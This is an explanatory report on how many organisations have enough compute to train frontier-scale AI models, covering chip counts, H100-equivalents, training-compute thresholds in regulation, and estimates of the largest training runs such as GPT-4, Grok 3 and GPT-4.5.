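# How many actors hold enough compute to train frontier-scale AI models

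## What it means to hold enough compute

The largest AI models are trained in data centres where tens of thousands of specialised chips work on a single calculation for weeks or months. Only a limited number of organisations can assemble that many chips. That number depends on the size of the calculation, how many chips exist, who controls them, and what one counts. Companies disclose only part of this information, so most figures are estimates. A large share come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public evidence about AI models, chips and data centres.

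### Operations, speed and chips

A training run turns a blank model into a working one by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends counting only the main run and leaving out later fine-tuning, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total. The paper was written before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became common, so the 1% may not hold for newer systems.

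The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second and at that speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A single A100 would need about 2,100 years to train GPT-4 at peak speed (own arithmetic), and longer in practice, since no run keeps its chips at peak speed throughout. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation.

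Chips vary in make and generation, so a chip count alone is a poor measure of compute. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and that of Amazon's Trainium2 as 1,299 trillion, which makes one Trainium2 equal to about two thirds of an H100e. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e. The unit compares speeds on paper, and a chip with a good specification may do worse in real use. The speeds compared must also be for the same precision. The A100 figure above is for 16-bit operations, so dividing the H100's 8-bit figure by it would exaggerate the gap between the two chips.

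The AI compute stock is all the AI chips in the world. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running, assuming chips take about three months to go from delivery to operation.

Training runs differ so much in size that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate. That is 22 times as much as GPT-4, or about 1.3 orders of magnitude more (own arithmetic). Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, not five. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites growth of four to five times a year in the compute used to train frontier models. At that pace, it grows by an order of magnitude in about a year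 and a half.

### Owning chips, using them, and having trained on them

A company can "have" enough compute in the sense that it owns the chips, runs its work on them, or has already trained a frontier-scale model. The number of companies that qualify varies a good deal with the definition.

A company can use a large amount of compute while owning little of it. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but it owned very little of that. It rents from cloud companies, as does Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, so a count of owners would leave out two of the best-known developers of large models. Most of the owners are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip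 Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that these five own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Adding the figures for owners and users together would count some chips twice, because Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company in *AI Chip Owners*. A chip that Anthropic rents from Google is included in Google's total as an owner and in Anthropic's as a user.

To judge who could carry out a training run, it is better to start with who uses the compute than with who owns it. In spring 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Anthropic gained the ability to train on those chips, though xAI still owned them. Ownership matters more over a longer period, because the owner decides whether to renew the lease or rent to someone else.

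Figures for the compute a developer uses still overstate what it could put into one training run. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and training, and in 2024 most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final runs. Cloud partners also operate compute to sell a developer's models to their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this compute changes the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25%. It arguably shouldn't be counted toward training capacity, since the developer may not be able to switch those chips to other work.

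A capable actor has enough chips for a run of a given size, and a demonstrated actor has completed such a run, or is estimated to have. Neither group contains the other. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, it began with developers known to have the hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. The resulting list, current as of mid-2025, has no model from Microsoft but includes models from Inflection, Mistral and Aramco, which were not among the initial developers.

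The evidence for the two groups also differs. Showing that a firm could train a frontier-scale model requires an estimate of its chips, usually with a wide uncertainty interval. Evidence that it has trained one has to come from a published model, and some developers may train large models without announcing them, as Rahman, Owen and You (2024) point out in *Tracking large-scale AI models*. They catalogued 81 models above 10^23 FLOP but did not cover how many organisations could build such models. Counts of models are generally much easier to find than counts of capable actors.

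Whether an actor has enough compute also depends on the size of the training run. Epoch AI notes that a laboratory with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time. The leading developers now all have enough chips for a run of that size, but some may not have enough for the next record-size run.

### Models, developers and the unit of counting

Epoch AI's list has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, but they come from 12 developers (own count). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33.

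The number of models depends on what counts as one model. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI counts distinct training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This rule is hard to apply when a developer publishes little. The list of 33 has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on an existing model at least as capable as its GPT-4o. Counting developers avoids most of this problem because a duplicate entry for OpenAI doesn't change the number of companies.

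Counting the actors with enough compute requires deciding whether an actor is a whole firm or only its AI laboratory. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, but its laboratory, Google DeepMind, used perhaps 1.6 million (Epoch AI's interval is 1.0 to 2.5 million). The rest served cloud customers and Google's own products, such as search and advertising. The firm is the right unit for judging what Google could do if its management ordered it, while the laboratory is the right unit for judging what its researchers can do this month. Outsiders cannot separate the two precisely because the laboratory's work also goes into Google's ordinary products.

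It is even harder to define how much compute a state holds. The China category in Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips owned by companies headquartered there, not necessarily by the Chinese government. It excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. A state could also be said to hold all the chips on its territory, whoever owns them, or only those its own agencies run. Rahman and colleagues faced a similar problem when they classified DeepMind's models by country. They assigned the models to the United Kingdom until DeepMind merged with Google Brain in April 2023, and treated them as multinational afterwards.

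### Fixed and moving thresholds

Counting the actors with enough compute requires a threshold, which can be fixed or moving. A fixed threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP of training compute in the European Union's AI Act, stays the same as models grow. A moving threshold depends on the largest training run to date. For example, it might include every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning call moving thresholds "frontier-connected".

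Epoch AI's list shows how the choice of threshold affects the count on a single day. The largest training run on the list was Grok-3's, and one tenth of that was 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Except for the 33, the counts in the table are this report's own, made from the list.

| Cut-off in mid-2025 | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, fixed | 33 | 12 |
| 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the largest run | 6 | 5 |
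| 10^26 FLOP, fixed | 2 | 2 |

These numbers are uncertain. Three of the six models in the middle row have estimates within 15% of the cut-off, and Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the six, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. One of the two models above 10^26 FLOP is Claude Opus 4, for which Epoch AI considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible. Another eight models have no figure beyond a judgement that they exceed 10^25. All eight come from OpenAI or Google, which are already in the middle row, so they could raise its number of models to 14 but would leave the number of developers at five. In the bottom row, they could raise the number of developers from two to four.

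Counts based on a fixed threshold and counts based on closeness to the largest training run diverge over time. GPT-4 will always be above 10^25 FLOP, but it stopped being within an order of magnitude of the largest run when Grok-3 appeared. The running total of models above a fixed threshold can only rise, while the number near the largest run can stay level for years or fall. Readers also need to check whether a published count is a running total or covers one year's releases. Kumar and Manning give running totals for fixed thresholds and single-year counts for moving ones, so the two are not directly comparable.

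The cut-off can also be set by rank. Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. This definition is useful for following trends but not for counting the models at the top, because there are always ten. The number of companies that developed those ten can still vary.

### Who needs the count

Regulators need this count to know how much work they are taking on. Kumar and Manning warn that governments which underestimate the number of models above their thresholds may build too little capacity to enforce their own rules, or may burden more companies than they meant to. In a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, the people who drafted the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers would come under the Act's obligations for systemic risk. That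 assumption looks badly wrong when compared with the count of 33 models, but about right for mid-2025 when compared with the count of 12 developers, especially since some of the 12 may not offer their models in Europe.

In a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the US Commerce Department sought a broader count, covering American companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models, planned to, or had "the computing hardware necessary" to do so. The last group includes any company able to develop such models, whether or not it has trained one. The department wanted the count partly to judge whether the government should stimulate development for national defence. The executive order behind the proposal also required owners of large computing clusters to report them. Heim and Koessler distinguish this kind of threshold, which applies to possession and to operations per second,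 from a threshold on training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An agreement between governments to limit or supervise very large training runs would need to include, above all, the actors capable of such runs. An agreement among only those who have already trained at some size does little if a dozen others could start next month. Its practicality depends a good deal on whether it would need five parties or fifty. Compute owners matter even when they train nothing themselves, because they can see what their machines are doing. One advantage of training compute that Heim and Koessler list is that outside parties, such as the companies providing the chips, can verify how much a developer uses without learning its trade secrets.

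Competition analysts look at the same figures for signs of market power. Kumar and Manning use the largest model's share of a year's training compute as a rough measure of concentration. If one run takes half of the total, at most two developers can have trained at that size, and if it takes 5%, at most twenty can have. In their data the share was 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022. The share gives only an upper limit on the number of developers, since the remaining compute may have gone into hundreds of small models. It also doesn't show who owns the compute, which a competition authority would care about. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's own.

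For all of these purposes, an analyst first estimates the size of the training run in FLOP and converts it into a number of chips working for a number of days. A list of chip owners and users becomes informative after this step, because a holding is large or small only in relation to a run. The next step is to count the actors with enough compute, either for a run of a fixed size or for one close to the largest, with firms and states counted separately. The analyst can then project the count into later years and, last, consider what the numbers imply about concentration. Errors in the early steps affect the later ones. If the estimate of the run is twice the true figure, a run of the same length seems to need twice the chips, and every company whose holding lies between the two amounts is wrongly left off the list.

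## Converting a training run into chips and days

If the training compute of a run is known, one division gives the number of chips it needs:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

The term in brackets is the work one chip does over the whole run. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 396 trillion a second, or about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 H100s. The table applies the same assumptions to runs of other sizes and lengths (own arithmetic).

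| Training compute | H100s for 60 days | H100s for 100 days | H100s for 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 4,900 | 2,900 | 1,100 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 49,000 | 29,000 | 11,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 244,000 | 146,000 | 54,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 488,000 | 293,000 | 108,000 |

The table gives the average number of chips dedicated to the run over its length. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly acquired chips partway through with some engineering effort, so a run could start with fewer chips than the average and finish with more.

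The formula works well for a run whose details are public. Epoch AI reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, using 16,000 H100s for 72 days in 16-bit arithmetic. Those figures imply a utilisation of about 41% (own arithmetic).

Some estimates are given in chip-hours, which already account for peak speed and utilisation. For example, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, or about 102,500 H100s running for 100 days (own arithmetic).

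### Utilisation and precision

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data, either from their own memory or from other chips. Runs also stop when hardware fails. Meta's logbook for OPT, an earlier language model, describes a cluster of 128 machines that could not train for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual attention. A published utilisation figure may cover only the hours when the model was training. If so, the time lost to stoppages has to be subtracted from the number of days, or the formula will give too few chips.

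In its 2025 projections of model counts, Epoch AI assumed 20 to 60% utilisation, based on the range in its historical data. In estimates based on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, it assumed only 15 to 35% for the main phase of training. At 15%, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 78,000 H100s, and at 35% it needs 33,000 (own arithmetic). If the lower range also holds for the largest American developers, the 40% in the table is too high. Both ranges are assumptions, though, and at least one large run, Llama 3.1, reached about 40%.

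Precision is the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. For a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, the two choices together give the following numbers of H100s (own arithmetic):

| Utilisation | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59,000 | 29,000 |
| 40% | 29,000 | 15,000 |
| 60% | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Changing the assumed precision without checking the utilisation figure is a mistake. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's peak speed, but a chip that was waiting for data will probably still be waiting, so utilisation is likely to fall. The central assumption in Epoch AI's 2025 projections can equally be read as 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation or 8-bit at 25%. Either way, an H100 does about 495 trillion operations a second, and the run needs about 23,000 H100s (own arithmetic). The number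 of chips needed depends on the product of peak speed and utilisation, which outsiders may be able to estimate better than either factor alone.

Developers have been moving towards 8-bit training. In 2024 Epoch AI expected large runs to switch by 2030, and its *AI Chip Sales* database now describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at major laboratories. Specification sheets can also be misleading, because chipmakers often advertise a "sparse" speed, which relies on skipping zeros in the calculation and is twice the ordinary, or dense, speed. Large training runs generally can't use it. The H100's sparse 16-bit speed equals its dense 8-bit speed, so the two are easy to confuse.

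A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 98,000 H100s under the least favourable assumptions (16-bit precision, 20% utilisation and 60 days). Under the most favourable (8-bit precision, 60% utilisation and 270 days), it needs about 3,600, a 27th as many (own arithmetic). Neither extreme is likely, but a chip count quoted without its assumptions could be based on almost any combination between them.

### How long a run can last

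Run length affects the answer more than the other two choices, and typical runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

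There is an economic limit to this, which Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, derive from a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, and buys all its chips on the day S when the run starts. The speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g. The compute the developer has by the deadline is then proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

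Starting later raises the first factor, because the chips are better, and lowers the second, because less time remains. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g × (T − S) = 1, so the best run length is 1/g. A longer run would achieve less by time T than one that started later on better chips.

The 2022 estimate for hardware alone, g = 0.281 a year, gives a best training run length of about 3.6 years. But algorithms also improve, and a developer may have to fix much of its training recipe at the start. In that case the two growth rates add up, and the best length is shorter. Epoch AI's updated figures are 1.35 times a year for hardware and 3 times a year for algorithms. These equal continuous rates of 0.30 and 1.10, and 1/1.40 of a year is 8.6 months (own arithmetic), which matches Epoch AI's published estimate. Its 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty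 comes from algorithms, where the plausible range is 2 to 6 times a year. The best length would be about 12 months at the low end of that range and 6 months at the high end (own arithmetic).

Growing budgets could shorten runs further, since a developer that waits has more to spend. In the 2022 analysis, adding this effect to the other two lowers the best run length to 6.5 months. The effect is weaker if the developer can spend new money on extra chips during the run, because it then gets the larger budget without waiting. Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation for that case in 2026 and got 10.2 months.

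About nine months is best read as an upper limit. On the updated figures, a 100-day run delivers 71% as much compute, adjusted for better algorithms, as a run of the ideal length, while a two-year run delivers 46% (own arithmetic). Stopping early loses fairly little of this compute, and developers have other reasons to do it, such as competitive pressure to release models often and the risk of tying up chips in a plan that goes wrong. Renting can also favour short runs, because a developer that needs only a small part of a cloud company's capacity has an incentive to wait and then use many chips briefly, though this is less realistic for the largest runs.

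Epoch AI's two forecasts differ on how soon run lengths will reach the limit. If the trend of 1.4-fold growth a year continues, they reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The 2025 projections start from 100 days, based on runs such as GPT-4 and Grok-3, and project that the median length will grow by only about 13% a year. After two years of growth from 100 days, a run would last 196 days at the faster rate and 128 at the slower, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 15,000 or 23,000 H100s respectively (own arithmetic).

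Once runs stop getting longer, all further growth in training compute has to come from more, faster or better-used chips. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and run length 1.4 times, the computing speed used for the largest run has to grow about 3.2 times a year. If run length stays fixed, that speed has to grow 4.5 times a year (own arithmetic), which would make it harder for smaller developers to keep up.

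### The trap in H100-equivalents

Estimates of a firm's compute are usually in H100e, and for many fleets it works well enough to compare them directly with the number of H100s that the formula gives. But one H100e is defined by the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. A fleet's H100e should be multiplied by the H100's speed at the precision of the run, which is 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic. Using the 8-bit figure for a 16-bit run overstates the fleet's capacity by a factor of two.

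That correction assumes the other chips in the fleet also run half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit. Epoch AI finds that speed usually scales this way, with exceptions. For chips that don't support 8-bit, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses their 16-bit speed instead. If it divides that by the H100's 8-bit speed, as the definition seems to imply, a chip as fast as an H100 in a 16-bit run counts as half an H100e. The unit also leaves out the 4-bit speed of newer chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications and tests from a semiconductor research firm, lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit peak (own arithmetic).

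Peak speed also leaves out how fast a chip can move data. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which compares Chinese and Western chips, calls operations per second "only half the story". IFP, an American think tank, describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, so each counts as about one H100e. But the H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes a second and the H100 at 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis. The B200 reads at 8. For work that depends mainly on memory, an H200 could be worth up to 1.4 H100s (own arithmetic).

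The gap can be large for a whole fleet. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an index that measures capacity for running AI agents by combining arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The index measures inference (running finished models), so its growth rate doesn't apply to the main phase of training, but it is more relevant to reinforcement learning.

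### Reinforcement learning

Developers build most large language models in at least two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge body of existing text, and the chips can process long stretches of it in parallel. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which the model writes one small piece of text at a time. The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece, so they spend more of their time waiting than in pre-training.

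Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35% for pre-training. If the formula uses a single utilisation for the whole run, it will usually understate the number of chips needed. It is safer to calculate the chip-days for each phase separately and then add them.

Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP devotes 80% of its operations to pre-training at 25% utilisation and 20% to reinforcement learning at 12.5%, the middle of each range. On H100s in 16-bit, pre-training takes 3.7 million chip-days and reinforcement learning 1.9 million. To finish in 100 days, the run needs about 56,000 chips. It would need 47,000 if all the operations were pre-training, and 70,000 if half were reinforcement learning (own arithmetic).

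The same gap matters when the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning is known in chip time. In the first example, reinforcement learning takes a third of the chip time but supplies only a fifth of the FLOP. If a developer reported spending equal time on the two phases with the same chips, an outsider who assumed equal training compute would overestimate the total.

Fleets with the same H100e can also differ a good deal in how well they do this work. The forum post *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (2025) argues that a large model generates text much more slowly if it doesn't fit within one or a few groups of tightly linked chips. H100s come in groups of eight, while Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72 system links 72 chips and Google's groups are larger still. If so, adding more small groups lets a developer generate more answers at once but doesn't speed up each long answer. The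 post doesn't measure the effect on training, so it gives a reason for caution about H100e totals but no correction factor.

### Spreading a run over several data centres

The formula treats all the chips as one pool, although a large firm's chips sit in many places. This need not matter for runs up to about 10^27 FLOP, which can fit in a single data center. xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, could complete a run that size in just under 100 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit (own arithmetic). Larger runs, or runs completed in less time, may need more than one site, mainly because of electricity. Epoch AI expects the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, which may be hard to supply at a single location.

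The simplest way to split a run across sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. The sites calculate how the parameters should change, exchange their results, and all apply the same combined update before the next batch. Google did this across nearby buildings for Gemini 2.5, and Nvidia has tested it on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centres 1,000 km apart.

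The sites have to finish each exchange quickly enough that the chips don't sit idle. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP across 23 American sites on a 4,800 km fibre network. The run uses 10 gigawatts and lasts about 100 days at 30% utilisation. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI estimates that size at about 1.1 billion tokens (small pieces of text) for this run. With batches that large, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, which leaves just under five seconds for each.

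To keep the delay to 5%, or five extra days, each exchange can take at most a quarter of a second. The signal's travel time accounts for only 24 milliseconds of that. Sending the data takes most of the rest and requires links of 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

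The example is deliberately hard because it assumes the whole run is pre-training. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, since copies of the model can generate their attempts without constant communication. Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as they can get enough power for it, because long-distance network links add points of failure and complicate the engineering.

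Over an ordinary internet connection, such as a business line of 10 gigabits a second, sites could exchange updates in under a second only for a model of up to about 560 million parameters, far smaller than today's large models. Other training methods exchange less data, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that developers using this approach are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. For a firm with several data centres, it is therefore reasonable to add up the chips at sites joined by dedicated high-capacity links. Without evidence of such links, it is safer to compare only the chips at the firm's largest site with those needed for a large pre-training run.

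## Estimating the size of the largest training run

Estimating how many chips a training run used requires knowing its training compute, which the developers of the largest models rarely publish. By our count, of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only Inflection-2 has a figure that comes directly from the developer's announcement. Outsiders estimated the rest, using methods that vary considerably in reliability.

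### Four methods

The best evidence of a training run's size is the developer's own figure, because the developer knows how much compute it used. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), forecasters estimate the chance of a run of 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and the rules give developers' statements precedence over third-party estimates.

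Many statements give only a comparison or a limit, though. Inflection announced that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than Inflection had reported for the model's weaker predecessor, so Epoch AI recorded 10^25 FLOP instead. The blogger Willison (2025) records that Anthropic told a writer in 2025 that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, which gives little more than an upper limit.

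Even an exact compute figure depends on the convention for counting operations. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, counts that step as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would report half as much compute for the same training run.

The second method multiplies the size of the model by the amount of training data, measured in tokens:

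training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the run took

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

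Epoch AI prefers this method to the next one because it needs no assumption about utilisation. The usual mistake is to use a model's total parameter count. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. If a model has eight times as many parameters as it uses per token, using the total overstates the compute eightfold. The formula also leaves out much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token before the model's parameters are adjusted.

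The third method rearranges the chip formula to estimate compute, multiplying the number of chips by training time, peak speed per chip and utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes both this method and the direct count of operations. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% utilisation typical for large runs. For Llama 3.1, which used 16,000 H100s for 72 days in 16-bit arithmetic, that range gives 3.0 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP (own arithmetic), which agrees well with the direct count.

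Meta had published its hardware, but the evidence for GPT-4 is secondhand. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from late 2025, leaked data that SemiAnalysis examined suggest that the training run used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At the same utilisation, this gives 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP (own arithmetic). The range looks narrow because it covers only uncertainty about utilisation and run length, not the possibility that the leak is wrong.

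### Working backwards from scores and costs

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its hardware, analysts can still estimate its training compute from its performance. Epoch AI collects scores on standard tests for models with known training compute, fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each test, and uses it to find the compute that matches the unknown model's score. It then takes the median across tests. Newer training methods produce better scores from the same compute, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

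To test this, Epoch AI left out models whose training compute it knew and estimated their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low, while the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. By our count, two of the seven estimates put a model above 10^25 FLOP when its known compute was below it, an error that matters when counting models above a legal threshold.

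None of the models in the test exceeded 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the factor of 2.2 may not hold for the largest runs. It appears not to hold for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The model's test scores imply 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimated in an analysis of OpenAI's spending that the company trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, that gives 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with a geometric mean of about 2.6 × 10^26 (own arithmetic). Even with the fewest chips and the shortest run, utilisation would have to fall to 21% to match the estimate from test scores.

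Other evidence supports the higher range. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the GPT-4.5 run needed more compute than one cluster could supply and was "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant compute, ten times GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^26. OpenAI also charged 10 to 15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. Lockwood thinks this probably reflects the model's size, though size alone doesn't determine training compute. The estimate from test scores is therefore probably too low by a factor of three or four.

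Cost is about as rough a guide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $80 million, at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour and 30 to 50% utilisation in 16-bit, the training compute could be from 7 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's figure of 3.6 × 10^25, estimated from test scores, is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. A stated cost may also cover only the final run or include failed attempts.

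### The record since GPT-4

The table follows the largest known run over time. The labels for the first three models are those on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Reported chips and training time | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware details and test scores | Low-precision |
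| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, training time and xAI's statements | High-precision |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Grok 3's run, scaled up | Not on the list |

Epoch AI's main database uses different labels, which are easier to interpret. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within about 30. Epoch AI's example of a Speculative estimate is GPT-4's, which depends on secondhand reports. Taken literally, the label puts GPT-4 between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic), a far wider range than the reports about its cluster suggest. The labels describe broad classes of evidence, so they are a poor substitute for an error range worked out for one model. They also don't affect how the RAND forecasting question is resolved, so a Speculative entry of 10^27 FLOP would settle it unless the developer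 gave a different figure.

The table's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4, and errors in the two estimates could easily account for the difference. Some forum estimates based on Google's reported chips put Gemini 1.0 Ultra higher, at about 8 × 10^25. The table's estimate for Grok 3 is nine times its estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Even if Grok 3 is overestimated by half, it used far more training compute than any model Google or OpenAI released in 2023.

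Grok 3 is the earliest model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 may have passed that level earlier if the hardware estimate is right, since Epoch AI thinks its training run probably ended in September 2024. Even then, it would not have been the largest run for long.

Grok 4's estimated training compute is less than 10% above Grok 3's, so it is unclear whether xAI used more compute at all. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. The published figures are also only loosely consistent. At peak 16-bit speed, Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would deliver 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so reaching the estimated 5 × 10^26 would require 57% utilisation. In 8-bit arithmetic it would require 29%, which is more plausible. If xAI trained in 16-bit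 at 30 to 50% utilisation, the total would be 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic). Some forum writers also prefer an estimate of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, because xAI said it had used ten times as much compute as for Grok 2.

This record is biased toward developers that discuss their hardware publicly, as xAI and its owner do more than most competitors. Nine of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list have high-precision estimates, and none of the nine comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which together developed more than half the list (own count). The largest known run is therefore the largest that outsiders could estimate. A larger one could have gone unnoticed, particularly at a developer whose training compute is hard to estimate.

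### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Each new generation of GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, so GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

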